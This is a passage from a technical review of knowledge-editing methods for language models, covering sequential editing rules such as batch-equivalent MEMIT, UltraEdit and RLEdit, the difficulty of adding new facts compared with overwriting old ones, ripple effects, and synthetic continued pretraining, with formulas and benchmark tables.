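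The length of the keys limits this kind of exact protection. Each key in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 numbers, so there are at most 14,336 independent directions, and the model's original knowledge already occupies many of them. EvoEdit ignores very small overlaps, which leaves more directions for new edits but makes the protection approximate.

### Controlling the size of each change

Gupta and colleagues turned their diagnosis into a method, ENCORE, with two changes to MEMIT. The search for a new value stops as soon as the wanted answer is the most probable one in all the contexts used for the search. The method also penalises the distance between the new matrix and the original, which adds one term to MEMIT's formula:

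Δ = (V₁ − W₀K₁) K₁ᵀ (λK₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and λₙ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger λₙ shrinks the change in every direction, including directions that the sample of old keys misses.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, ENCORE scored 88.8 per cent on the edited prompts and 78.2 per cent on paraphrases, while MEMIT scored 49.7 and 49.3 per cent. These scores only compare the probabilities of the new and the old answer, so MEMIT did no better than chance. Average performance on six general language tests stayed close to the unedited model's throughout the ENCORE run.

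Early stopping alone raised AlphaEdit's score on the edited prompts from 72.7 to 88.4 per cent, which supports the view that overfitting is harmful. It also cut the time per edit by 39 to 76 per cent, depending on the method and model. However, ENCORE's run edited 10,000 facts in 100 updates of 100 facts each, so it shows only that a model can remain usable after 100 successive changes to its weights.

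### Training an editor on whole sequences

MEND's small networks learn to edit one particular model, and each edit makes the real model less like the one they trained on. RLEdit, the method of Li and colleagues, trains such a network on sequences of edits instead. It borrows its set-up from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The network proposes a weight change, the change alters the model, and the next proposal has to suit the altered model. The reward is higher when

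- the model gives the new answer and leaves unrelated answers alone,
- recent earlier edits still work, with less weight on older ones,
- the weight change is small.

RLEdit updates the weights of its editing network only after the network has made a whole sequence of edits, so it learns from their combined effect. Li and colleagues applied 8,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B in 400 batches of 20. RLEdit succeeded on 89.4 per cent of the edited prompts, AlphaEdit on 86.8 per cent and MEND on none. With Mistral-7B, RLEdit reached 71.1 per cent and AlphaEdit fell to zero. Each RLEdit edit took about 0.2 seconds, including its share of the training time.

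Liu and colleagues got a very different result when they gave RLEdit one fact per update. On Llama-3-8B it succeeded on 93.8 per cent of zsRE edits after 300 updates and on none after 6,000. They suggest that RLEdit takes earlier edits into account only while its network is training. The number of separate weight updates therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number of facts.

### Lifelong normalisation

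The longest run so far comes from Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, who applied two million edits. Their method needs neither a search for a new value nor a marked subject in the prompt. For each fact, it records the hidden state h at the position of the answer and the gradient g, which indicates how the layer's output should change. It joins them into one list, z, and rescales every number in it:

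ẑ = (z − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all edits so far, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. UltraEdit splits ẑ back into its two parts, h̃ and g̃, and computes the weight change in one step:

v = −η‖h̃‖²g̃ and Δ = (HᵀH + I)⁻¹HᵀV

Here η sets the step size, and H and V hold the hidden states and the vectors v for all the facts in the batch. As edits alter the model, its hidden states and gradients drift, and the running averages keep later updates on the same scale as earlier ones. Gu and colleagues call this lifelong normalisation. When they removed it, success on 20,000 zsRE edits fell from 84.5 to 36.2 per cent, averaged over three models, and it fell to 1.1 per cent when they kept the normalisation but froze μ and σ.

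They also argue that the rescaling makes MEMIT's sample of old keys unnecessary. This is only approximately true, because rescaling numbers one by one does not remove the correlations between them.

The two-million-edit run used questions written from Wikidata triples and edited 100 facts at a time. Llama-3-8B then correctly answered 83.5 per cent of the edited questions and 79.1 per cent of the paraphrases, about two points less than after 20,000 edits. Its score on unrelated questions was 78.1 per cent, compared with 68.7 per cent after 20,000 edits, perhaps because the edits also taught the model how to answer questions of this type.

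Gu and colleagues tested general abilities after 20,000 edits and found almost no change, but they did not repeat those tests after two million edits. zsRE was the only dataset on which they had another language model mark the answers.

### A sequential rule that matches batch editing

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues noted that MEMIT can insert 10,000 facts in one batch without ruining a model. In their tests on Llama-3-8B, however, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits when edits were applied one after another. They asked whether a sequence of single edits could reach exactly the same weights as the batch, since the facts and the objective were comparable.

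It can, if the editor keeps two running totals. With W₀ as the original matrix, kᵢ and vᵢ as the key and wanted value of edit i, and rᵢ = vᵢ − W₀kᵢ as the change that edit requires, the totals after j edits are

Aⱼ = λK₀K₀ᵀ + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kⱼkⱼᵀ

Bⱼ = r₁k₁ᵀ + … + rⱼkⱼᵀ

MEMIT's batch solution for these j edits is W₀ + Δⱼ, where Δⱼ = BⱼAⱼ⁻¹. When the next edit arrives, with key k and required change r, the totals become Aⱼ₊₁ = Aⱼ + kkᵀ and Bⱼ₊₁ = Bⱼ + rkᵀ. Since Bⱼ = ΔⱼAⱼ = Δⱼ(Aⱼ₊₁ − kkᵀ), the new batch solution is

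Δⱼ₊₁ = Bⱼ₊₁Aⱼ₊₁⁻¹ = Δⱼ + (r − Δⱼk) kᵀAⱼ₊₁⁻¹

Adding W₀ to both sides gives the rule for the weights themselves:

**Wⱼ₊₁ = Wⱼ(I − kkᵀAⱼ₊₁⁻¹) + (r + W₀k) kᵀAⱼ₊₁⁻¹**

Since r + W₀k is simply the wanted value v, the rule also has a shorter form:

Wⱼ₊₁ = Wⱼ + (v − Wⱼk) kᵀAⱼ₊₁⁻¹

The editor measures the difference between the current output and the target output, then corrects it, mostly in directions that neither the old keys nor the earlier edits use. Statisticians and engineers have long used the same calculation, which they call recursive least squares.

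In the two-key example, let λK₀K₀ᵀ be 0.1 times the identity matrix. The first edit sets W to (0.91, 0), and the second changes it to (0.67, −2). The outputs for the two keys are then 0.67 and −0.67, so the model places both universities in the right city. Making both edits in a single batch gives the same weights.

Liu and colleagues use these formulas to explain why other editors fail. Plain sequential MEMIT leaves earlier edits out of A. AlphaEdit and similar methods include them, but in the paper's formulation they use r where the rule above has r − Δⱼk, so they ignore the effect of earlier edits on the new key. In the example, this omission would leave the second university at −0.08, which has the correct sign but is close to zero.

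The formulas also lead to different limits on the size of the weights after t edits:

| Type of editor | Fastest possible growth of the norm |
|---|---|
| Ignores earlier edits | In proportion to t |
| Includes earlier keys in A | In proportion to log t |
| Matches the batch solution | Stays below a fixed limit |

When A includes earlier keys, it grows with every edit, so edit number s can add at most an amount proportional to 1/s. The total after t edits is therefore at most proportional to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, which grows like log t. In the batch solution, A and B grow at the same rate, so their quotient stays bounded. The proofs assume that keys and required changes have a maximum size and that the keys cover all directions. If an editor is already ruining the model, the keys or required changes can exceed that maximum size, and the weights can then grow faster than the bounds in the table.

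The weights can still change under a fixed limit. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the norm of the first edited layer rose from 170 after 1,000 CounterFact edits to 212 after 10,000. The norms of the other four edited layers rose by 4 to 12 per cent.

### How well the rule works

Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits to each of four models, one fact per update. The table gives results, in per cent, for the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT on Qwen3-8B. An edit counts as successful only if the new answer is the model's top prediction, which is stricter than the usual CounterFact score. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

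| Test | 1,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact: edited prompts | 98.8 | 95.7 | 91.3 |
| CounterFact: paraphrases | 54.4 | 51.6 | 49.0 |
| CounterFact: unrelated prompts | 11.3 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| MMLU after CounterFact edits | 72.5 | 72.5 | 70.5 |
| zsRE: edited prompts | 94.8 | 93.4 | 90.9 |
| zsRE: paraphrases | 89.1 | 86.7 | 84.5 |
| zsRE: unrelated prompts | 38.2 | 37.8 | 37.2 |
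| MMLU after zsRE edits | 73.5 | 74.5 | 70.5 |

The decline is gradual, with no collapse. Half of the CounterFact edits fail when the prompt is reworded, but the failure rate was about the same after only 1,000 edits, so sequence length is not the main reason.

The low scores for unrelated prompts are hard to interpret as the share of answers preserved. In the same study, SERAC and GRACE scored only 21.6 per cent on this measure with Llama-3-8B, although both leave the original weights unchanged. A batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit scored 20.8 per cent with the same model, which suggests little damage. There is no such comparison for Qwen3-8B, whose score fell by about a fifth between 1,000 and 10,000 edits.

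The rule is mathematically exact, but computers round numbers, and the rounding errors carry over from one update to the next. Liu and colleagues compared three implementations. The fastest updates both the inverse of A and the weights step by step. Its success rate on 10,000 CounterFact edits was 81.2 per cent, compared with 91.3 per cent for the batch. Recomputing the inverse each time raised the success rate to 88.2 per cent. Only the third version, which keeps the totals A and B and recalculates the weights from W₀, matched the batch.

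The reported running time of nine hours for 10,000 edits, compared with 15 to 28 hours for other editors, is for the fastest and least accurate version. Inverting the matrices at every step takes an estimated 8 to 10 more hours. But A and B are plain sums, so a developer who releases weekly updates could add up the week's edits and invert the matrices once. Storage does not grow with the number of edits.

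The proof also holds only if the keys and required changes are computed from the original model. This works when the editor changes one layer or treats several layers independently. Standard MEMIT changes one layer before measuring the next, so the equivalence no longer holds. When Liu and colleagues tested their rule in that setting, success on CounterFact was 89.7 per cent with values from the original model and 93.8 per cent with values from the current one. Editing in a single batch reached 92.1 per cent, so losing exact equivalence did little harm.

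### Changing the same fact repeatedly

In *Serial Lifelong Editing via Mixture of Knowledge Experts*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for facts that change more than once, such as which team holds the NBA title. They took questions from zsRE and a collection of counterfactual questions, had GPT-4o write alternative answers, removed the unsuitable ones by hand, and kept a sequence of eight answers per question. After the last edit, the model should give the eighth answer.

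In one experiment, Llama-2-7B received either 1,000 edits to different facts or 1,000 edits to only 125 facts, with one edit per update. The table shows the percentage of zsRE questions answered correctly. WISE has two versions, and the table uses the one that keeps its memories separate.

| Method | 1,000 facts, one edit each | 125 facts, eight edits each |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 4 | 2 |
| GRACE | 98 | 1 |
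| WISE | 81 | 67 |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 83 | 85 |

GRACE retains almost every edit but fails completely when answers change again. Cheng and colleagues explain that methods with added memories tend to store old and new answers separately, so a question may retrieve an outdated one. Their method has several memories, which they call experts. It sends each edit to the expert that responds more strongly to the edit's question than to an unrelated one, and the new answer then overwrites the old one. If no expert responds clearly, the method picks one at random.

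MEMIT's result is little help in judging how it handles repeated changes to the same fact, because the model had already collapsed in the ordinary test. In principle, an editor that changes weights one fact at a time should handle them well, because in the two-key example a second edit to k₁ would replace the first completely. The batch-equivalent rule treats all edits as true at once, so the targets 1 and −1 for the same key would cancel out and leave an output of 0. To avoid this, a developer would have to subtract the old edit from A and B before adding the new one. Neither CounterFact nor zsRE tests this case.

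The benchmark uses invented answers and scores only the latest one, so it does not test whether a model that has learned the current president's name still knows who held the office in 2018.

### How far the first charge still holds

Kim and colleagues' complaint applies to the early studies of ROME and MEND, but in terms of numbers it no longer applies to the field. The headline totals need careful reading, so the table lists edits and weight updates separately for the main long runs.

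| Method | Edits | Facts per update | Weight updates | General abilities tested after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENCORE | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 edits |
| EvoEdit | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 2,000 edits |
| RLEdit | 8,000 | 20 | 400 | 3,000 edits by task, 15,000 as an average |
| UltraEdit | 2,000,000 | 100 | 20,000 | 20,000 edits |
| Batch-equivalent MEMIT | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 edits |

Even 100 monthly updates would cover eight years, so the smaller counts are enough for many developers. A service that corrects facts as they change would need the larger counts.

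The evidence on general abilities is weaker. In the usual tests, a model classifies the sentiment of a sentence, judges its grammar, compares two sentences or answers multiple-choice questions. None of the tests involves writing a program or following a long argument. The scores Liu and colleagues report on these tests move in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per test. With so few questions, a real loss of two or three points would be hard to tell from chance.

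The edited facts also differ from those a developer would have to update. CounterFact uses false facts, zsRE uses old ones, and UltraEdit's two million come from a database of existing facts, not from a record of what changed. Thede and colleagues' half-million Wikidata updates are closer to real use. On those, UltraEdit's success rate with Llama-3-8B fell from 79.6 per cent after 17,000 edits to 69.0 per cent after 500,000, a much larger drop than on its own benchmark.

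## Why adding a fact differs from changing one

Kim and colleagues complain that editing research seldom adds new facts. Their complaint is about the kind of fact tested, however many edits the tests contain. This lack of new facts follows almost directly from how the field defines its task.

### A definition that starts from an old answer

*MindBridge* (2025) gives the usual definition. An edit takes a triple with subject s, relation r and object o, and replaces only the object:

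(s, r, o) → (s, r, o\*)

The paper's example is the US president changing from Biden to Trump. The definition has the old object o on its left side, so it covers only facts that already have an answer.

The editing formulas are less restrictive than the definition. ROME needs a key for the subject and a value that produces the new answer, but it doesn't use the old answer, so a developer can run it on a fact that has none. The definition matters mainly because researchers use it to choose what to test.

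Even benchmarks built from real events test changes to existing facts. *MQuAKE* (2023) compares copies of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023 and uses changes of office, such as Rishi Sunak replacing Boris Johnson as the UK's head of government. *AKEW* (2024) counts a triple as a real-world update only if its object differs between two dates. A triple about a company that opened in 2022 has no earlier object, so neither benchmark would include it.

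Some of these edits no longer overwrite or add a fact, because some models already give the new answer. *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* tested five unedited models on the questions from MQuAKE's real-world part, and they answered between 35 and 76 per cent of them correctly.

### What a new subject lacks

Suppose a model's training text ends in early 2021. Changing the UK's head of government from Johnson to Sunak in the model is an overwrite. If two engineers start a company called Norvane in Lisbon in 2022, every fact about Norvane is an addition. An addition differs from an overwrite in three ways.

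**A new fact has no old answer to suppress.** The UK edit has to make "Sunak" more probable than "Johnson", which appears often in that role in the model's training text. For Norvane's home city, the model has at most a weak guess. *LMEnt* (2025) counted how often a subject and an answer appear together in a model's training text, then placed a false answer in the model's input. The models were less likely to give the false answer when the original one was strongly associated with the subject, as Paris is with France. This test did not change any weights, but it suggests that adding a fact should be easier than overwriting one in this respect.

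**The model has no established representation of the subject.** ROME and MEMIT take their key from the last token of the subject's name. By that token, a model has usually combined the tokens of a familiar name into a representation of the country or person. "Norvane" would be split into word pieces that appeared only in other words during training, so its key might vary more with the surrounding text or resemble the keys of similar names. An edit could then fail in a new context or affect other subjects. MQuAKE's changes of office cannot reveal either problem, because the offices belong to countries and organisations that the model already represents.

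**A new company brings many facts to teach at once.** The UK edit changes one fact about a country and leaves thousands of others alone. For Norvane, the model has to learn the founding date, founders, home city, product and chief executive. ROME and MEMIT handle several edits to the same subject badly.

### Several facts about one subject

Two facts about the same subject have nearly the same key. In the earlier example, the matrix could give the right output for both universities because their keys differed. If the keys had been identical, it would have given the same output for both, whatever its weights.

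When edits arrive one after another, the layer's output for the shared key becomes the newest value. The layer keeps earlier facts only if that value also contains them.

In a batch, MEMIT computes a separate value for each fact. Suppose n facts share the key k, and fact i needs the layer's output to change by dᵢ. The least-squares solution then aims for the average. If we ignore the term that protects old keys, the result is

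Ŵk = W₀k + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

With ten facts, each gets only a tenth of the change MEMIT computed for it, mixed with a tenth of the change computed for each of the other nine.

Dong, Shen and Xia measured the effect in *MEMIT-Merge* (2025), using 100 facts about people from Wikidata, each with a different relation, such as doctoral advisor. In one test they attached all 100 facts to the name John Smith, and in the other they attached each fact to a different name. The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded when all 100 were in one batch.

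| Model | MEMIT, 100 subjects | MEMIT, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 30 | 55 |
| GPT-J | 100 | 27 | 51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 38 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99 | 31 | 67 |

Few updates would need 100 facts about one person, but MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply with only two facts about the same subject and fell below 50 per cent with ten.

Dong and colleagues' remedy, MEMIT-Merge, searches for a single value that makes the model answer all the questions about a subject correctly. This can work because later layers use the rest of the question to select the relevant information. MEMIT-Merge's success rate stayed above 90 per cent at batch sizes where MEMIT's had fallen to about 50. It did much worse with 100 facts about one subject. On Llama-3-8B, only 44 per cent of those edits still worked when the question was reworded, compared with 91 per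 cent when the facts were about different subjects.

The wording of the edit also matters. In "John Smith's father is", nothing comes before the name, so every fact about him has the same key. "The name of the father of John Smith is" puts the relation before the name, which changes the key. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this wording raised the average distance between keys for the same person from 0 to 10.5, while keys for different people were about 26 apart. Edits succeeded more often when the keys were further apart.

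*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (NAACL 2025) is a broader study. CounterFact averages only 1.1 edits per subject, so it could hardly have revealed the problem. The study's benchmark, S2RKE, has 22,064 edits for 4,503 subjects, an average of 4.9 each, or 9.6 for subjects who are people. Duan, Duan and colleagues tested six editors on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, repeating each test 30 times with different edits. ROME, MEMIT and PMET, a variant of MEMIT, did clearly worse when all the edits shared a subject, whether the edits were made in batches or in sequence. Fine-tuning, MEND and a method that edits individual neurons were hardly affected, but they were generally less effective to begin with.

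To find the cause, Duan and colleagues checked the first edit in a sequence after making the last one. The first edit scored much lower when the last one was about the same subject. They also compared the keys for pairs of edits on GPT-J. When both edits were about the same subject, their keys pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity close to 1), and the first edit succeeded much less often.

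Both studies attach false facts to existing names, so neither measures the effect of adding facts about a new subject. The interference should matter at least as much for new subjects, because a developer can leave most facts about an existing person unchanged but must add every fact about a new subject such as Norvane through an edit.

### How often real updates are additions

*WikiFactDiff* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2024) counts what changed in Wikidata between 4 January 2021 and 27 February 2023. It labels each triple as new, obsolete or static (unchanged), then groups the triples by subject and relation. Each group with at least one new or obsolete triple counts as one update.

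| Type of update | What it means | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an object | One new triple takes the place of an obsolete one | 32,875 | 10.0% |
| Add an object | A new object joins one that is still valid | 1,533 | 0.5% |
| Add a relation | A known subject gets a kind of fact it lacked, such as a date of death | 155,105 | 47.3% |
| Add an entity | The subject itself is new, such as ChatGPT | 132,857 | 40.5% |
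| Archive | All the triples are obsolete and nothing replaces them | 2,798 | 0.9% |
| Other | Rarer combinations | 2,520 | 0.8% |

About 88 per cent of the updates are additions. Only 10 per cent are replacements, which fit the standard definition of an edit, and few of those are changes like a new prime minister. Ammar Khodja and colleagues later cut the population updates among the replacements by a factor of 14, which left 10,412 of the original 32,875 replacements. This implies that roughly 24,000 of the original replacements were new population counts.

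The share of additions is partly an artefact of the database. An old fact about an obscure village may have been missing from Wikidata in 2021 and so appear as a new relation in 2023. The count of new entities is more reliable because each needs a recorded creation date after January 2021. New entities alone outnumber replacements four to one. But the table counts database entries without weighting them by how often users ask about them. A chatbot probably gets more questions about one new president than about thousands of obscure new subjects.

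Ammar Khodja and colleagues then tested editing only on the 10,412 replacements, because they judged that existing methods could handle nothing else. The methods did about as well on these real changes as on CounterFact's invented ones. After a ROME edit to GPT-J, the new answer was on average 95.5 percentage points more probable than the old one on the edited prompt, and 59.5 points more probable on rewordings. They left additions to future work, on the grounds that these would need new algorithms. (EvolvingQA, the benchmark by Kim and colleagues, does test new facts, but only for continual pre-training.)

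Some updates mix the types. Cristiano Ronaldo played football for Juventus at the first of the two dates and for Al-Nassr at the second, and belonged to Portugal's national team at both. The update has to remove Juventus but keep Portugal, although both are answers to the same question about his teams. An edit that simply replaces the object could delete Portugal instead. *SetKE* (2025) treats facts with several correct objects as a separate editing problem and studies how new objects overwrite others that are still valid.

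### Facts that should follow from an update

A single change can make other answers wrong. If the UK has a new prime minister, the prime minister's spouse is also a different person. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects, and they usually test them with a benchmark called RippleEdits. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains the tests with an edit that gives the musician Prince a different sibling. The edited model should then

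- name the new sibling's profession when asked about the profession of Prince's sibling,
- name the new sibling when asked about the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince,
- give the same answer for Prince Roger Nelson, the musician's full name,
- still name the same mother.

*SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 single edits about well-known subjects. AlphaEdit passed every test with an alternative name. It correctly answered 48 per cent of questions like the one about the sibling's profession and 21 per cent of those about facts that follow logically from the edit. On questions like the one about Paisley Park Records, AlphaEdit, MEMIT and the paper's own method all scored zero, probably because they tie the new fact to the name "Prince", which doesn't appear in the question.

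*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured two opposite failures for five editors on GPT-J. On average, the editors changed 62.5 per cent of the facts that should have changed, but also 64.7 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit changed 66.8 per cent of the first group, which was above average, and 71.2 per cent of the second, the most of any editor. Facts were more at risk of unwanted change when their keys were close to the key of the edited fact.

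One remedy is to work out an edit's consequences first and edit those facts too. *ChainEdit* (2025) does this with logical rules, such as that a person's mother is the spouse of that person's father. If an edit gives Alice a new father, the system queries the model for his spouse's name and adds a second edit that makes her Alice's mother. This rule is wrong for many families. The two edits also share a subject, so they can cause the interference described above.

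Huang and colleagues also generate related facts, but they choose the new values together, with penalties that keep the changes compatible and limit damage to facts that should not change. Their system rejects an edit if the planned values do not produce the right answers. On Llama-3-8B, it scored 72.1 per cent for logical consequences, against 63.1 per cent for the next best method. All the methods received the related facts along with each edit, which may explain why the scores are much higher than those in *SUIT*.

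Ripple effects are mostly a problem when an edit changes a fact, because the model has already learned many other facts that depend on the old answer. Little in the model depends on a new company like Norvane. But the model has to connect the new company to facts it has already learned, so that after learning Norvane is based in Lisbon, it can also answer that Norvane's home country is Portugal.

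### Learning from texts, stories and live data

Three recent projects go beyond isolated overwrites. They differ in which part of an addition they handle.

In December 2025, Cao, Ji and colleagues introduced EvoEdit, which is unrelated to Lyu and colleagues' method of the same name. Each edit is a free-text passage of about 142 words containing several connected facts, for example about a journalist's career. The benchmark has 16,835 such passages, with questions that range from filling a gap in the passage to working out how long someone held a job.

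The method fine-tunes the model on the passage while making small random changes to the numbers that represent each token, so the model relies less on exact wording. It then limits forgetting by blending the most important weights with those from the original model and from the model before the latest update.

The study scores answers with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely their wording matches a reference answer. After 2,000 passages, Llama-3 scored as follows:

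| Method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| No editing | 37.5 |
| ROME | 1.1 |
| MEMIT | 15.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 19.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 60.4 |
| EvoEdit (free text) | 64.9 |

The three triple-based editors made the model worse. To use them, Cao and colleagues had to convert the passages into triples with an automatic tool, which lost information and often produced several triples about one subject. EvoEdit does only modestly better than plain fine-tuning, and it also forgets a good deal. In a separate test with 2,500 passages, it scored 87.4 on new passages but only 37 to 42 on earlier ones.

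The passages teach many facts at once, as adding new knowledge requires. But a language model rewrote them to contain false information about existing people and organisations, so the benchmark still doesn't test whether a model can learn about new subjects.

**Background stories.** Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, argue that models fail to use new facts because they learn them in isolation. In their method:

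1. Another language model writes a short story around the new fact, for example that Robert Sterling has become chief executive of McDonald's.
2. The model being updated writes questions that combine this fact with something it already knows, such as "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?"
3. One copy of the model answers with the story in its input. A second copy, which usually doesn't see the story, learns to give the same answers through a LoRA adapter.

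The study includes a new benchmark, FictBio, with realistic changes of officials, chief executives and headquarters. The new office-holders are fictional people with short biographies, so they cannot have appeared in the model's earlier training data. The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly without reasoning first. "Simple questions" is a version of the method that trains only on direct questions about the new fact.

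| Method | Reworded direct questions | Questions that build on the new fact | Questions that need two or three new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7 | 3.0 | 13.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 4.3 | 15.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 86.5 | 36.5 |
| Simple questions | 98.2 | 88.7 | 62.5 |
| Full method | 99.4 | 93.8 | 71.9 |

When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the full method's score in the last column rose to 99.0, but AlphaEdit's success on the original edit questions fell from 96.5 to 17.5 per cent. The drop is a serious weakness now that many models reason before they answer. The scores in the last column warrant caution because they are consistent with a test of only 32 questions run three times.

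The study also shows that a model can return to a strong old answer after an edit. On a set of false overwrites, such as Swedish becoming Japan's official language, the version trained only on final answers scored 89.0 per cent on questions that build on the edit. When the same version used step-by-step reasoning, it scored 43.6 per cent. In one case, its output included the edited fact, labelled it fictional and then gave the earlier answer. Training on written-out reasoning raised the score to 83.0 per cent. Results were also worse when a bare fact replaced the story.

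FictBio is closer to a real addition than the free-text benchmark is, because its people are new and have biographies. But they still replace the holders of existing offices. Gao and colleagues tested sequential updates in only five batches. They also found that models sometimes apply a new fact where it doesn't belong.

*Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing*, from August 2025, introduces CRAFT, a Chinese benchmark that researchers can refresh from official sources. It contains 4,468 monthly figures from China's National Bureau of Statistics and 7,800 from the accounts of 390 listed companies. Before editing, five models answered between 0 and 1.8 per cent of the questions correctly. Most edits therefore add a fact rather than change one, though usually about a subject that already existed. The benchmark also uses pairs of edits to test whether a model can combine new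 facts, for example by calculating a debt ratio of 0.5 for a company with assets of 2 million and liabilities of 1 million.

After sequential editing of Llama-3.1-8B, ROME succeeded on 21.6 per cent of the statistical edits and 4.3 per cent of the company edits. WISE reached 47.5 and 32.7 per cent. Each company has 20 figures in the full dataset, so having several edits about the same company may have contributed to ROME's failure. The study doesn't separate this from the effect of making many edits in sequence.

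The same study proposes KEDAS, which succeeded on over 99 per cent of edits in both parts. It correctly answered 81.2 per cent of the combined questions for the statistics and 56.0 per cent for the companies. KEDAS stores each fact in three wordings and looks up relevant ones for each question. A LoRA adapter, trained once beforehand, helps the model use them. If a filter finds nothing relevant, the original model answers alone.

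Kim and colleagues' criticism therefore still applies to ROME, MEMIT and similar methods, which have trouble with several facts about one subject and have had little testing on subjects new to the model. The more successful methods for new information use further training (free-text editing and background stories) or retrieval (KEDAS), so they lose much of the speed and simplicity of changing one matrix with a formula.

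## Short edit prompts compared with training on running text

Kim and colleagues' third criticism, that editing acts only after pre-training, contains two claims. The first is that pre-training has already organised the model's knowledge, which may make it harder to change. The second is that an edit uses one short prompt and one answer, whereas pre-training uses long and varied documents. Timing and form need separate tests, because a developer can also edit with long texts or include short questions in pre-training.

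Take Norvane, the invented company from the previous section. In next-word training on an article about it, with tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, every token counts towards the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

L(article) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

An edit typically has a prompt π, such as "Norvane is based in", and an answer o, "Lisbon". Only the answer counts:

L(edit) = −log p(o | π)

The form of an edit therefore differs from pre-training in how varied the text is and in which words the model learns to predict.

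### Why one wording is not enough

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented people to test the effect of variety, so that the model could not have learned the facts elsewhere. They wrote a six-sentence biography for each of 100,000 people, giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained a small model from scratch on the biographies alone, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and then tested it on the same kinds of questions about the other half.

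| Biographies in the training text | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| One per person, facts always in the same order | 9.7 |
| Five wordings per person, facts always in the same order | 41 |
| One wording per person, sentences shuffled five times | 70 |
| Five wordings per person, each with its sentences shuffled | 96.6 |

When trained on one biography per person, the model stored the text almost perfectly. Given the preceding words of a biography, it predicted the first token of each fact more than 99 per cent of the time, but it could not use the same facts to answer a question. A model more than five times as large, trained on the biographies 1,350 times, failed in the same way.

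To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read a person's facts from the model's hidden states at different points in the biography. When the model had been trained on one fixed biography per person, a classifier identified the employer only about 2 per cent of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. The model had in effect learned that someone born on a certain day who studied communications at MIT works at Meta, and a question that gives only the person's name lacks those cues. When the model had been trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, a classifier could read all six facts almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them.

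This result only partly supports the criticism of editing. The single biographies were running text, and every word counted in the loss, yet the model could recall the facts only when each person's biography was written in several ways. A short edit prompt avoids one fault of the single biographies, because no other facts come between the subject's name and the answer. But it gives the model just one way of asking for the fact, and edits often fail when the question changes.

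The 9.7 per cent score probably overstates the problem for a large model. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave only some of the people varied biographies, accuracy also rose for the people who had just one. A model that has read many different texts about well-known people may therefore store a new person's facts more usefully than a model that has read only one biography of each person.

### Rewriting a few documents into many

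New facts often first appear in very few documents, such as a company's website or a revised manual. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, developed a method for this case, called EntiGraph. They started with 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in all. The smallest collection they list from recent work on adapting models to a specialist field has 14.9 billion tokens, over 10,000 times as many. The method has three steps:

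1. GPT-4 lists the important people, places, concepts and other entities in a document.
2. GPT-4 writes new texts about how pairs and triplets of these entities are related in that document.
3. Llama 3 8B continues next-word training on the new texts, mixed with some general text to limit forgetting.

The second step expanded 1.3 million tokens to 455 million, about 350 times as many. The researchers then asked 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the articles and books, each with four options, so guessing would get about 25 per cent right.

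| Model | Documents available when answering | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | None | 39.5 |
| Trained on EntiGraph's texts | None | 56.2 |
| Original Llama 3 8B | Passages found by retrieval | 60.4 |
| Trained on EntiGraph's texts | Passages found by retrieval | 62.6 |

Training on the original documents made the model slightly worse than no training at all. Yang and colleagues suggest that heavy training on such a narrow collection harmed the model's general English ability, and that each fact appeared in too few forms. Training on plain paraphrases helped less than EntiGraph, and they stopped at 38 million tokens because accuracy was improving so slowly. With EntiGraph, accuracy kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the text brought a similar gain.

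Rewriting helps even though it adds no information. Suppose Norvane's membership in a larger group is mentioned in one chapter of a book, and the name of the group's chair appears in another. A model trained on the book may learn both facts without connecting Norvane to the chair. A rewrite about Norvane and the chair makes the connection explicit.

The researchers turned this idea into a formula. They treat the documents as a network in which entities are points and stated relations are links. Each new text takes a random pair of entities and, if a chain of links joins them, spells out the connection. After t new texts, the share of pairs that the model knows is roughly

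Acc(t) ≈ p + C(1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

- p is the share of pairs that the original documents link directly.
- C is the further share that the model could learn from chains of links.
- μ(k) is the proportion of those pairs that are of type k, since some connections are easier to come across than others.
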